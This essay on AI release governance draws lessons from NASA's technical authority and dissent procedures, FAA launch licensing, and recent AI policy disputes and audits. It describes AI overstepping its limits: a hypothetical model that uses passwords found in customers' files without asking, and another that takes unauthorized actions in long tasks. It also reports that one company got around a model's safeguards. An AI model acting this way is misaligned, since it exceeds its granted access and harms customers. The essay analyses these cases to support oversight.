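In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether its technical authority system still met the intent of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The review team first recommended narrowing the system's scope, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). After the rest of the agency commented, NASA's leaders kept both the scope and the independent funding. They also told the chief financial officer to identify the minimum number of independently funded posts, along with any gaps and possible excess. NASA approved a plan for this work in September 2018 (NASA, 2018).

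At an AI company, the budget would have to cover computing time as well as salaries, because testers compete for the same scarce processors that the company uses to train models and serve customers. Suppose a model takes an unauthorized action in 1 out of every 100 long tasks. A tester who can run only 10 attempts has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of seeing it happen even once, and so will probably find nothing to report. The chance rises to 63% with 100 attempts and 95% with 300.

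OpenAI's history shows how easily such a budget can change. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise and turned down the team's requests for more. Fortune's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

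In early 2026, OpenAI researchers still applied to executives for computing credits and were sometimes refused, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). One person familiar with the company's research said work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that description and said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power.

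Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that OpenAI moved resources to safety work in August, reportedly between 5% and 10% of its computing. A new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. These are substantial amounts of computing for a company short of processors, but management made the shift and can reverse it when the next product needs the capacity.

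Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed a Financial Times report that the company had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its responsibilities among senior staff elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A similar dispute would be easier to settle at NASA, because each technical authority holds a formal delegation that someone has to grant or withdraw.

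A company could come close to NASA's arrangement if its board set the safety authority's budget each year, in both staff and processor hours. The authority would use that budget without needing anyone's permission. Only the board could vote to cut it during the year, and the authority would first tell the board which tests it would have to drop.

The nearest existing rule is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, which developers may sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. The Code also describes risk assessors as needing enough independence to avoid bias. It sets no minimum level of resources, so each developer largely decides what is appropriate.

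A sceptic can reply that whoever controls the company also controls the safety authority's budget. A board that wants a release can cut that budget as easily as a chief executive can. NASA has the same limitation, since its leaders fund both the programmes and the people who check them. NASA's arrangement protects a technical authority from the programme manager, who has the most immediate reason to want less checking, but not from the head of the agency.

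Separate funding would protect staff at AI companies less well than it protects NASA staff, because many of them own shares in their employer. A NASA engineer's pay does not rise when a rocket flies, but a tester whose savings depend on the next release has a personal stake in approving it, even if a separate budget pays their salary. To keep the authority independent, a company would have to pay the authority's staff mostly in cash, or in shares they could not sell for years.

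### Objections that someone has to answer

Named dissent deals with a different failure, in which an objection never reaches the person who decides. Thiokol's engineers gave a clear warning, but managers below the top of the launch organisation did not pass it on.

Under NASA's governance handbook, anyone raising a formal dissent must ask for it explicitly and give a clear rationale, since "vague or unyielding opposition" does not qualify. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present these jointly to the next level of management. A memo from NASA's chief engineer added that staff must report each dissent at least two levels above the original decision, and that every centre must keep a list of its dissents, showing the status of each and how high it has gone.

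For an AI company, the most useful part of NASA's procedure is that the people who disagree jointly write down the facts they agree on. A tester and a product manager who disagree about a release may be disputing what the model did, how often it did it, or how much it matters, and an executive who hears from them separately may not notice which. At NASA, the executive receives one document in which the two sides have already narrowed their disagreement, and has to answer it.

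*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also distinguishes channels that only report a concern from channels that resolve it. For a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, it proposes a process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection. This process would suit a company too. The panel's members ideally know the subject and come from outside the employee's chain of command. An employee who fears retaliation can remain anonymous by having a surrogate present the case. This weakens the "named" part of named dissent, but someone still signs the objection and can answer questions about it.

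California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their officers and directors of reports every quarter.

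The Act covers much less than NASA's formal dissent. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI employee who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra because it misled users might have struggled to show a danger on that scale. Hastings-Woodhouse sees the same difficulty in a federal law with a similar test, because experts disagree so widely about AI risks. The Act protects the person who objects, but it does not require anyone to answer the objection before a release, so a developer could comply fully with the monthly updates and still release the model between two of them.

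The EU Code is broader than California's law but less strict. Its signs of a healthy culture include letting workers challenge decisions openly, having internal channels for raising concerns that work, reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliating against those who take information about serious risks to the authorities. Neither the Code nor California's law gives an objector the right to a decision before the company acts.

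The most serious doubt about named dissent is whether people will use it. Employees who sign a dissent may anger colleagues whose bonuses depend on the release, and no rule can prevent every slight. NASA promises in its handbook that there will be no retribution, yet in 2025 more than 280 current and former employees sent a letter of formal dissent about changes at the agency, in which they described a "culture of fear", Flying reported.

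A company can make objecting easier by assigning it to someone as part of their job. If the safety authority must sign every release memo, whether it agrees or not, it cannot stay silent, and a refusal to concur is one of two ordinary outcomes. Junior employees can bring their concerns to the authority instead of signing an objection themselves. An employee whose concern the authority rejects would still need a personal right to take it higher.

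### Two "no go" votes in 2006

NASA's best example of named dissent, and its clearest record of dissent being overruled, comes from STS-121. This flight of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006 was the second mission after the loss of Columbia.

On the first mission after the accident, a piece of foam weighing about a pound (450 g) broke off a wind deflector on the fuel tank, so NASA removed the deflectors. Its engineers then worried about the ice-frost ramps, lumps of foam that covered more than 30 metal brackets on the tank to stop ice from forming. They tested a new shape in a wind tunnel, but it did worse than the old one. Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator, and the shuttle's managers decided to fly with the old ramps while engineers worked on a better design.

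*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that the largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds (40 g). Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds (90 g) could break away and, at the worst time and place, destroy the shuttle. NASA's engineers classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe within about 100 flights. The flight would be the shuttle program's first with a system that NASA had formally categorized as an unacceptable risk.

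That label was little guide to the risk of any one flight. Suppose "probable" meant an even chance of disaster over 100 flights. The risk would then be about 0.7% on a single flight and about 11% over the roughly 17 that remained. Griffin did not think the ramps belonged in the "probable" category, and some engineers considered the classification a close call.

The flight readiness review ended on 17 June with a poll of senior officials, who numbered about 20 according to Kestenbaum's (2006) report for NPR and about 25 according to the Sun Journal. Two of them said "no go": Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety and mission assurance. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) also described written objections from engineering groups, including one with members from three NASA centres that called the risk unacceptable. Most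 of those at the review disagreed, and Griffin made the final decision to launch.

Neither man appealed. Both thought the foam endangered the shuttle but not its crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station if they found damage in orbit. O'Connor also explained that a dissent would normally have led to another review at a higher level, but Griffin, the Administrator, had already heard the arguments at this one and accepted the risk. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that O'Connor had voted "no go" partly to push the decision up to the Administrator. O'Connor believed that accepting such a risk was a decision for the head of the agency, not the programme.

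O'Connor and Scolese left an unusually precise record of their objections. Senior managers sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness above a printed statement that they concur with the mission. Both men crossed out the statement and wrote their own, which *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) quotes. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because of the possible loss of the vehicle but did not intend to appeal. O'Connor also wrote that he was "no go", but added that he accepted Griffin's decision and concurred with proceeding. NASA published the documents. In a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006), they said they would have redesigned the ramps first but that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

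Griffin also explained in public what risk he was taking and why. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said, in remarks collected in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. The shuttle had to finish building the space station before its retirement in 2010, and he judged that waiting would put that at risk. He accepted that another major accident would end the programme.

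It also lets an outsider find the weak point in O'Connor's reasoning. The crew's safety depended on a rescue, and the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. He acknowledged that NASA would have had to feel "very comfortable" about launching again with that design. The Russian Soyuz capsules could also have brought people home, but more slowly.

Discovery flew safely and lost less foam than the previous mission. When a reporter invited Griffin to criticise the two dissenters, he declined (Satellite Today, *Shuttle Discovery Launch Doesn’t Resolve All Problems*, 2006). The safe flight did not prove him right, and treating it as proof would repeat the mistake NASA had made with the O-rings. If the risk was 0.7%, Discovery had a better than 99% chance of coming home whether or not launching it was wise.

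Scolese's career did not suffer, and he became NASA's associate administrator the following year. But Charles Camarda, who was less senior, said he was forced out as head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center days before the launch, according to the Associated Press' *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006). Camarda, the former astronaut who would later oppose Artemis II, had praised colleagues for voicing doubts about the flight. He gave no specific reason for his removal, and NASA would not comment, so it is uncertain whether his support for the dissenters had anything to do with it.

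### A register of overrules

When a NASA official overrules an objection, the explanation also goes to the officials above the person who objected. An AI company could collect such explanations in a register and show every entry to its board. Each entry would give the objection, the name of the person who overruled it, the reasons, and the result that would show the decision was wrong.

Each entry in the register makes one person answerable for a release, and the entries together could reveal the kind of drift Vaughan described, which is hard to see from inside because each step is small. If a company overruled its safety authority twice in one year and nine times in the next, the board would have reason to ask why. If these decisions clustered in the weeks after rivals released new models, that would be evidence of the competitive pattern that Barkett and colleagues propose to look for.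 An empty register would be harder to interpret, because everyone might have agreed or people might have been afraid to object.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, its written reasons do not have to name the person who made the judgement or mention a safety official's disagreement. With a register of these details, at least the board would have had answers to the questions that the company's announcement left open when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

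Lawyers would probably object to keeping a register of signed warnings that executives had rejected. California is suing OpenAI over its safety record, and such a register would be among the first things the state asked to see. Executives might then discourage staff from writing objections down, or staff might word them too mildly to warn anyone. Part of the answer is that the warnings often exist anyway, in emails and chat messages that don't include the executive's reply. A register would at least keep the executive's reasons next to the objection, and a careful answer to a serious warning is useful to a defendant.

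That will not reassure every company. Lawmakers could help by limiting how courts may use a register that a company keeps honestly. A partial precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an anonymous, no-fault scheme that Barkett and colleagues would like AI developers to imitate. A register of overrules cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to attach a name to a decision, but lawmakers could adapt the no-fault principle.

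### What needs a veto

Separate funding, written answers and a register all work without giving anyone the power to block a release. They improve what the decision-maker knows and make warnings harder to ignore. At the STS-121 review nobody used a veto, but the two "no go" votes still moved the decision from the programme to the head of the agency and led him to give his reasons. These measures do not stop an executive who understands the objection and is willing to sign anyway.

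The safety authority needs more than a right to appeal in three situations. Its objection has to put a release on hold until someone rules on it, because an appeal is pointless if the company can release the model in the meantime. The authority also needs the power to refuse waivers of the safety framework, as technical authorities have at NASA, because the framework does little if the manager it restrains can waive its rules. Finally, the case for requiring the authority's agreement is much stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights, which it cannot take back, than when it can withdraw the model within hours.

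A hold is much less drastic than a permanent veto, which weakens the argument that a safety official would block too much. Take the earlier hypothetical release, with benefits worth 100 units and a possible harm of 10,000, and suppose the benefits arrive evenly over 50 weeks. A two-week hold loses 4 units of benefit. It is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the harm by more than 0.04 percentage points, because 0.04% of 10,000 is 4. This calculation leaves out what a company may lose if a rival releases first, which could be far more than two weeks of benefits.

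Hastings-Woodhouse would give even more people the power to pause. In her proposed government project, any member of the technical staff could immediately stop a training run, but extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people. She compares this to the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line. With this approval rule, a junior employee's false alarm would delay the project by an hour rather than a month.

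### A release memo with two objections

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model on 20 May, in ten languages, with a feature that lets it operate customers' software. The developer's safety framework requires a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and the company must test the filter in every language in which it sells the model.

On 1 May the head of product circulates a release memo describing the test results and the remaining risks. A tester and an engineer add signed objections. The tester writes that the company has checked the filter only in English. The engineer writes that in 1 of 60 long tasks the model found a password in a customer's files and used it without asking.

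1. On 2 May the safety authority endorses both objections, which puts the release on hold. The objectors and the head of product write down what they agree on. Nobody disputes either observation, only how much it matters.

2. Over the next week the authority runs its own tests, using its own computing budget. The filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in English and seven other languages, but only 90% in the remaining two. The model uses a password it has found in 4 of 300 long tasks.

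3. On 9 May the head of product asks for a waiver so that the company can release the model in all ten languages and improve the filter later. The authority refuses. The head of product could appeal, but decides to drop the two languages.

4. No written rule covers the passwords. The authority recommends that the model ask permission before using one. The head of product replies in writing that customers will abandon a tool that keeps interrupting them. The authority does not concur in the remaining risk.

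5. On 12 May the chief executive hears both sides together and overrules the authority. The feature will go to 50 customers for a 30-day trial, without the permission step. She signs an entry in the register giving her reasons, and undertakes to end the trial if the model uses a password to enter a system that does not belong to the customer.

6. The engineer appeals to the board's safety committee, and the hold continues. A committee member asks how often the problem is likely to occur. Each customer is expected to run 20 long tasks a day, which makes 30,000 over the trial. At the rate the authority measured, the model would use passwords without permission about 400 times. Nobody had put that number in front of the chief executive.

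7. On 16 May the committee allows the trial but requires the model to ask before it uses a password. It may carry out other steps without asking. The chief executive adds the ruling to the register, and the company releases the model on 20 May in eight languages.

By refusing a waiver, the safety authority kept the weaker filter away from customers in two languages, and its hold gave the committee time to do its calculations before the trial began. The committee could also have sided with the chief executive and let the trial go ahead over the authority's objection. Even the rule that Barkett and colleagues propose would allow that, provided the committee's members were not themselves under pressure to ship.

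## The case for giving outsiders the power to block a release

In the hypothetical case, the safety authority could delay the release and refuse a waiver, but a committee of the company's own directors made the final decision. People who want outsiders to make that decision think every internal arrangement has the same flaw, which is that the company pays for its safety authority and can abolish it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

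The argument holds even if everyone is honest. In the earlier example, a company that would bear a tenth of the harm stood to gain from a release at up to ten times the risk that made sense for everyone combined. A board that looks after the company's fortunes weighs the same gains and losses as its chief executive, so appealing from one to the other does not correct the problem. OpenAI's directors have to set shareholders' interests aside on safety questions, but that requirement is a condition of OpenAI's restructuring and does not bind other companies.

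At NASA, astronauts or their official spokesperson must consent before a manager accepts a risk to them. An AI model can endanger people who have never used it, and nobody can ask all of them for consent. The nearest substitute is an official who acts on their behalf and is not paid by the developer.

A company also appoints its own safety staff and sets its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and no outsider could hold the company to it. NASA's Administrator could also weaken technical authority, but the President and Congress can hold the Administrator accountable, and neither profits from a launch.

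### How the FAA licenses private launches

NASA launches its own rockets without a licence. SpaceX and its rivals need one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation, which makes their position closer to that of competing AI developers. Before granting a licence, the FAA examines:

- whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy
- what the rocket will carry
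- the danger to the public
- the effect on the environment
- whether the company could pay for the damage it might cause, usually through insurance.

To pass the safety test under Part 450, the rules in force since 2021, a launch may cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public, or an average of one death or serious injury per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one person may not exceed one in a million. A rocket with a 1-in-500 chance of failing in a way that would hurt one bystander on average has 0.002 expected casualties, which is 20 times the limit. The company would have to change the rocket, the route or the area it clears of people. Every company faces the same limit, so none can win customers by exposing the public to more danger than the limit allows.

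The law gives the FAA 180 days to decide once it has accepted an application. A licence can last five years and cover many launches. The FAA can suspend or revoke it, and can stop a launch at once if the public is in danger. After SpaceX's first Starship test flight wrecked the launch pad in April 2023, the company led the investigation under FAA supervision. The FAA listed 63 corrective actions, and Starship did not fly again for seven months.

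A regulator can also make a company's own go/no-go procedure compulsory. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009, partly because the company had allegedly skipped a readiness poll due two hours before a launch in June 2023. SpaceX had asked to drop the poll from its procedures, and the FAA had not yet agreed. Without a regulator, a manager who skips such a step answers only to superiors, who may want the launch just as much.

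The FAA's independence is limited because the law also requires it to encourage the launch industry, which gives it some of the same mixed duties as NASA's managers. Its rules mainly protect bystanders, because Congress has barred it until 2028 from making most rules for the safety of people on board.

### What Anthropic proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei took the FAA's oversight of aircraft as his model. Anthropic had previously campaigned for laws requiring developers to disclose their procedures, because it was unclear which dangers would appear and how to test for them. Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding flaws in software, had removed that doubt for cyberattacks, and that biological dangers might come next.

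He proposed that a qualified third party test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could block a model's release. This power would cover only those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

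Anthropic published a more detailed framework on the same day. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

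An evaluator that a developer hires has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Anthropic's answer is a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers. Assignment matters because a developer could otherwise try several evaluators and use the result it likes best. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of passing a certain dangerous model. If the government picks one at random, the model has a 20% chance of getting through. If the developer can try all five, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, assuming that they judge independently.

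Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, went beyond releases to what a developer does in private. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarised his five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a release or stop internal training and use.
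3. Independent evaluators would work inside each developer with nearly the access of an employee.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The authorities could halt the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps in this direction, including trialing a 14-day wait and delaying its next training run by at least six weeks. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness caused, even if they obeyed every rule.

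thezvi supported most of this but doubted that the tests and audits would have "teeth". The large developers already test their models and use outside testers, and a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. The power to block a release is the part of the proposal that would give a bad result consequences.

Others suspect a commercial motive. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported in January 2026 that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to get rules that would handicap open models and limit competition. Amodei rejected the accusation. Tosin Akintola also called the November proposals anticompetitive in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026).

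The thresholds in Anthropic's framework address part of this charge by exempting small companies. The burden would be heaviest for a developer just above the thresholds. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. LeCun also has a point about open models, because nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator would have to be surer before approving their release. But that extra caution would be reasonable regardless of who proposed the rule or what they stood to gain from it.

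Investors did not seem to think the proposals would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the November essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though many things can move a share price in a single day.

### Public testers or private ones

Amodei left open whether a government agency or licensed private firms should do the testing. Sexton (2026) compared the two options in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

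The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Developers don't pay for its work, and it can consult the intelligence agencies more easily than a private firm could. But its budget is $15 million, and Sexton thought it needed at least $100 million a year. It also belongs to the executive branch, so if it could block releases, a president could use that power to punish a company for other reasons.

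Private auditors would be more independent of the White House. In a system of what Sexton calls independent verification organizations, the government would license the auditors and the developers would pay them. Sexton warned that in a badly designed system, the auditors could become "rubber stamps" for the companies that paid them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would use auditors of this kind. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objected that the bill never requires anyone to decide whether a model should be released. At NASA, by contrast, a launch needs positive approval even when no one has found an emergency.

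Sexton's own scheme would require an independent evaluation before each release. Any decision to block a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. People who defend critical infrastructure would get access first.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning for either system. The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted for the agency but were paid by Boeing. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA specialists did not learn the full extent of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

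In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the responding employees who held powers delegated by the government, 39% perceived undue pressure, even though their authority did not come from Boeing. This is strong evidence that a safety official on a developer's payroll is not independent enough.

The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX is less encouraging for people who would rely on a regulator. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after China and the European Union had done so, even though it had the independence and legal power to act sooner and had its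 own estimate of the danger.

An AI regulator would start with far less expertise in AI than the FAA had in aircraft. If CAISI had to approve every frontier model on its present budget, it would probably have to depend on tests that developers designed and ran, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

### A board that Meta pays and cannot dismiss

A company can also pay for an outside body and give up control over it. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that AI developers do this. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to rule on whether particular posts should stay on its platforms.

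They set several conditions for the board's independence. The company must not be able to take back the funding. Members serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody can remove them without cause. The board controls its own membership, which comes from many parts of the world. It judges the company by standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and it publishes the reasons for its decisions. Some of those decisions bind the company, and the company has to respond publicly to the others.

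Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, meets few of these conditions. The trust has real influence because its appointees now form a majority of Anthropic's board. But Yoshino and Lemos noted that the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that outsiders hardly understand.

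Meta's Oversight Board has made more than 200 decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. It has made over 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part. The board's rulings show that a company can accept binding decisions from outsiders when each one costs it little. Restoring or deleting a post hardly affects Meta's income, whereas a ruling against a new frontier model could cost a developer months of sales. A developer might never create a board with that much power, or might ignore its rulings, however secure the members' terms and funding were. A law could require developers to have such a board and obey it.

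### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already blocked a frontier model, without following any procedure like those above. On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI and security. It provided for voluntary government access to models but did not require developers to seek approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wrote in his June essay that the order should have made testing mandatory.

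That same week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and reported this to officials who had not taken part in the earlier testing. Sexton wrote that the directive did not follow from any systematic evaluation.

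The officials wanted Anthropic to fix the weakness before the model returned. In *AI #173*, thezvi argued that this was impossible because the weakness came from the model's ordinary skill at repairing software. The post also argued that other models could find the same flaws. The government eventually lifted the restrictions but, according to Sexton, did not explain why or say what had changed. It had not placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considered about as capable.

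Dean Ball, a former White House official who had worked on the administration's AI strategy, gave the most detailed criticism in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the voluntary order had turned into a licensing system in which nobody, including the officials who ran it, knew how to get a licence. By then OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. Ball expected officials to keep saying no until they had a standard that reassured them, and he doubted they could write a good one. Officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the centre's staff had reportedly spent weeks under orders to stop work.

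A rocket company applying to the FAA knows the casualty limit and the deadline for a decision, but Anthropic didn't know what risk the government would accept or when it would rule. Ball's complaint is therefore mainly about how the government used its power. He considered the dangers serious and wanted clear, predictable regulation.

He also pointed out that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. Even in a well-run licensing system, a review lasting 180 days, the limit for a launch licence, could take up most of a model's profitable life. Delay can also hurt safety, because developers improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use a model. Releasing it first to trusted organisations, as Sexton suggested, would provide some of that experience, but Ball feared a future in which only the government and a few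 powerful companies had the best models.

Akintola thought Amodei should have learned from the episode not to give the government more power. But the government suspended Fable 5 under powers it already had. Without a new law, it would keep those powers, and developers would still have no published criteria to cite when they objected. Amodei answered in November that any decision to block a model should follow a "well-defined administrative process". Akintola replied that Amodei had not defined an "unacceptable risk". This is a serious gap, because a company could receive a fair hearing, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and still not know what it had to prove.

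### Which rules could stop a release now

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a model unsafe can warn its developer but cannot stop the release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be endangered if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments.

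The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

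Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, however, so by the time it acts, people will usually already be using the model. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot remove the copies others have downloaded.

The Commission also has to find out that something is wrong. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of this duty is uncertain. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

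American states have so far focused on disclosure. Amodei describes both California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, an audit law that Anthropic supported, as transparency laws. An unfavorable audit could give customers, journalists or a court something to act on, but it does not by itself keep a model off the market.

Companies can also do the minimum that disclosure rules require. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its own use. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents.

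### METR's review of Anthropic

Some outsiders now see much more of a developer's work than any state law requires. METR, which compared developers' safety policies, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

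In a larger study, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup was due to AI.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably also crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

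At NASA, a technical authority with similar doubts could have withheld concurrence before anyone accepted the risk. METR gave its opinion nearly four months after the date in question, and Anthropic did not have to act on it.

Anthropic also controlled much of what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

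His second reason deserves weight, because publishing a guide to faster AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. But that reason also strengthens the case for a public regulator. METR could act only by informing the public, which could not see the evidence, while a regulator could examine the evidence in confidence and then act on it.

The private material revealed a difference in emphasis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell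 how close to two the estimate was.

In October, Anthropic agreed to better terms for a separate arrangement with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can still ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The heavy redactions in November were made under the older terms, so they don't show how well the new ones work.

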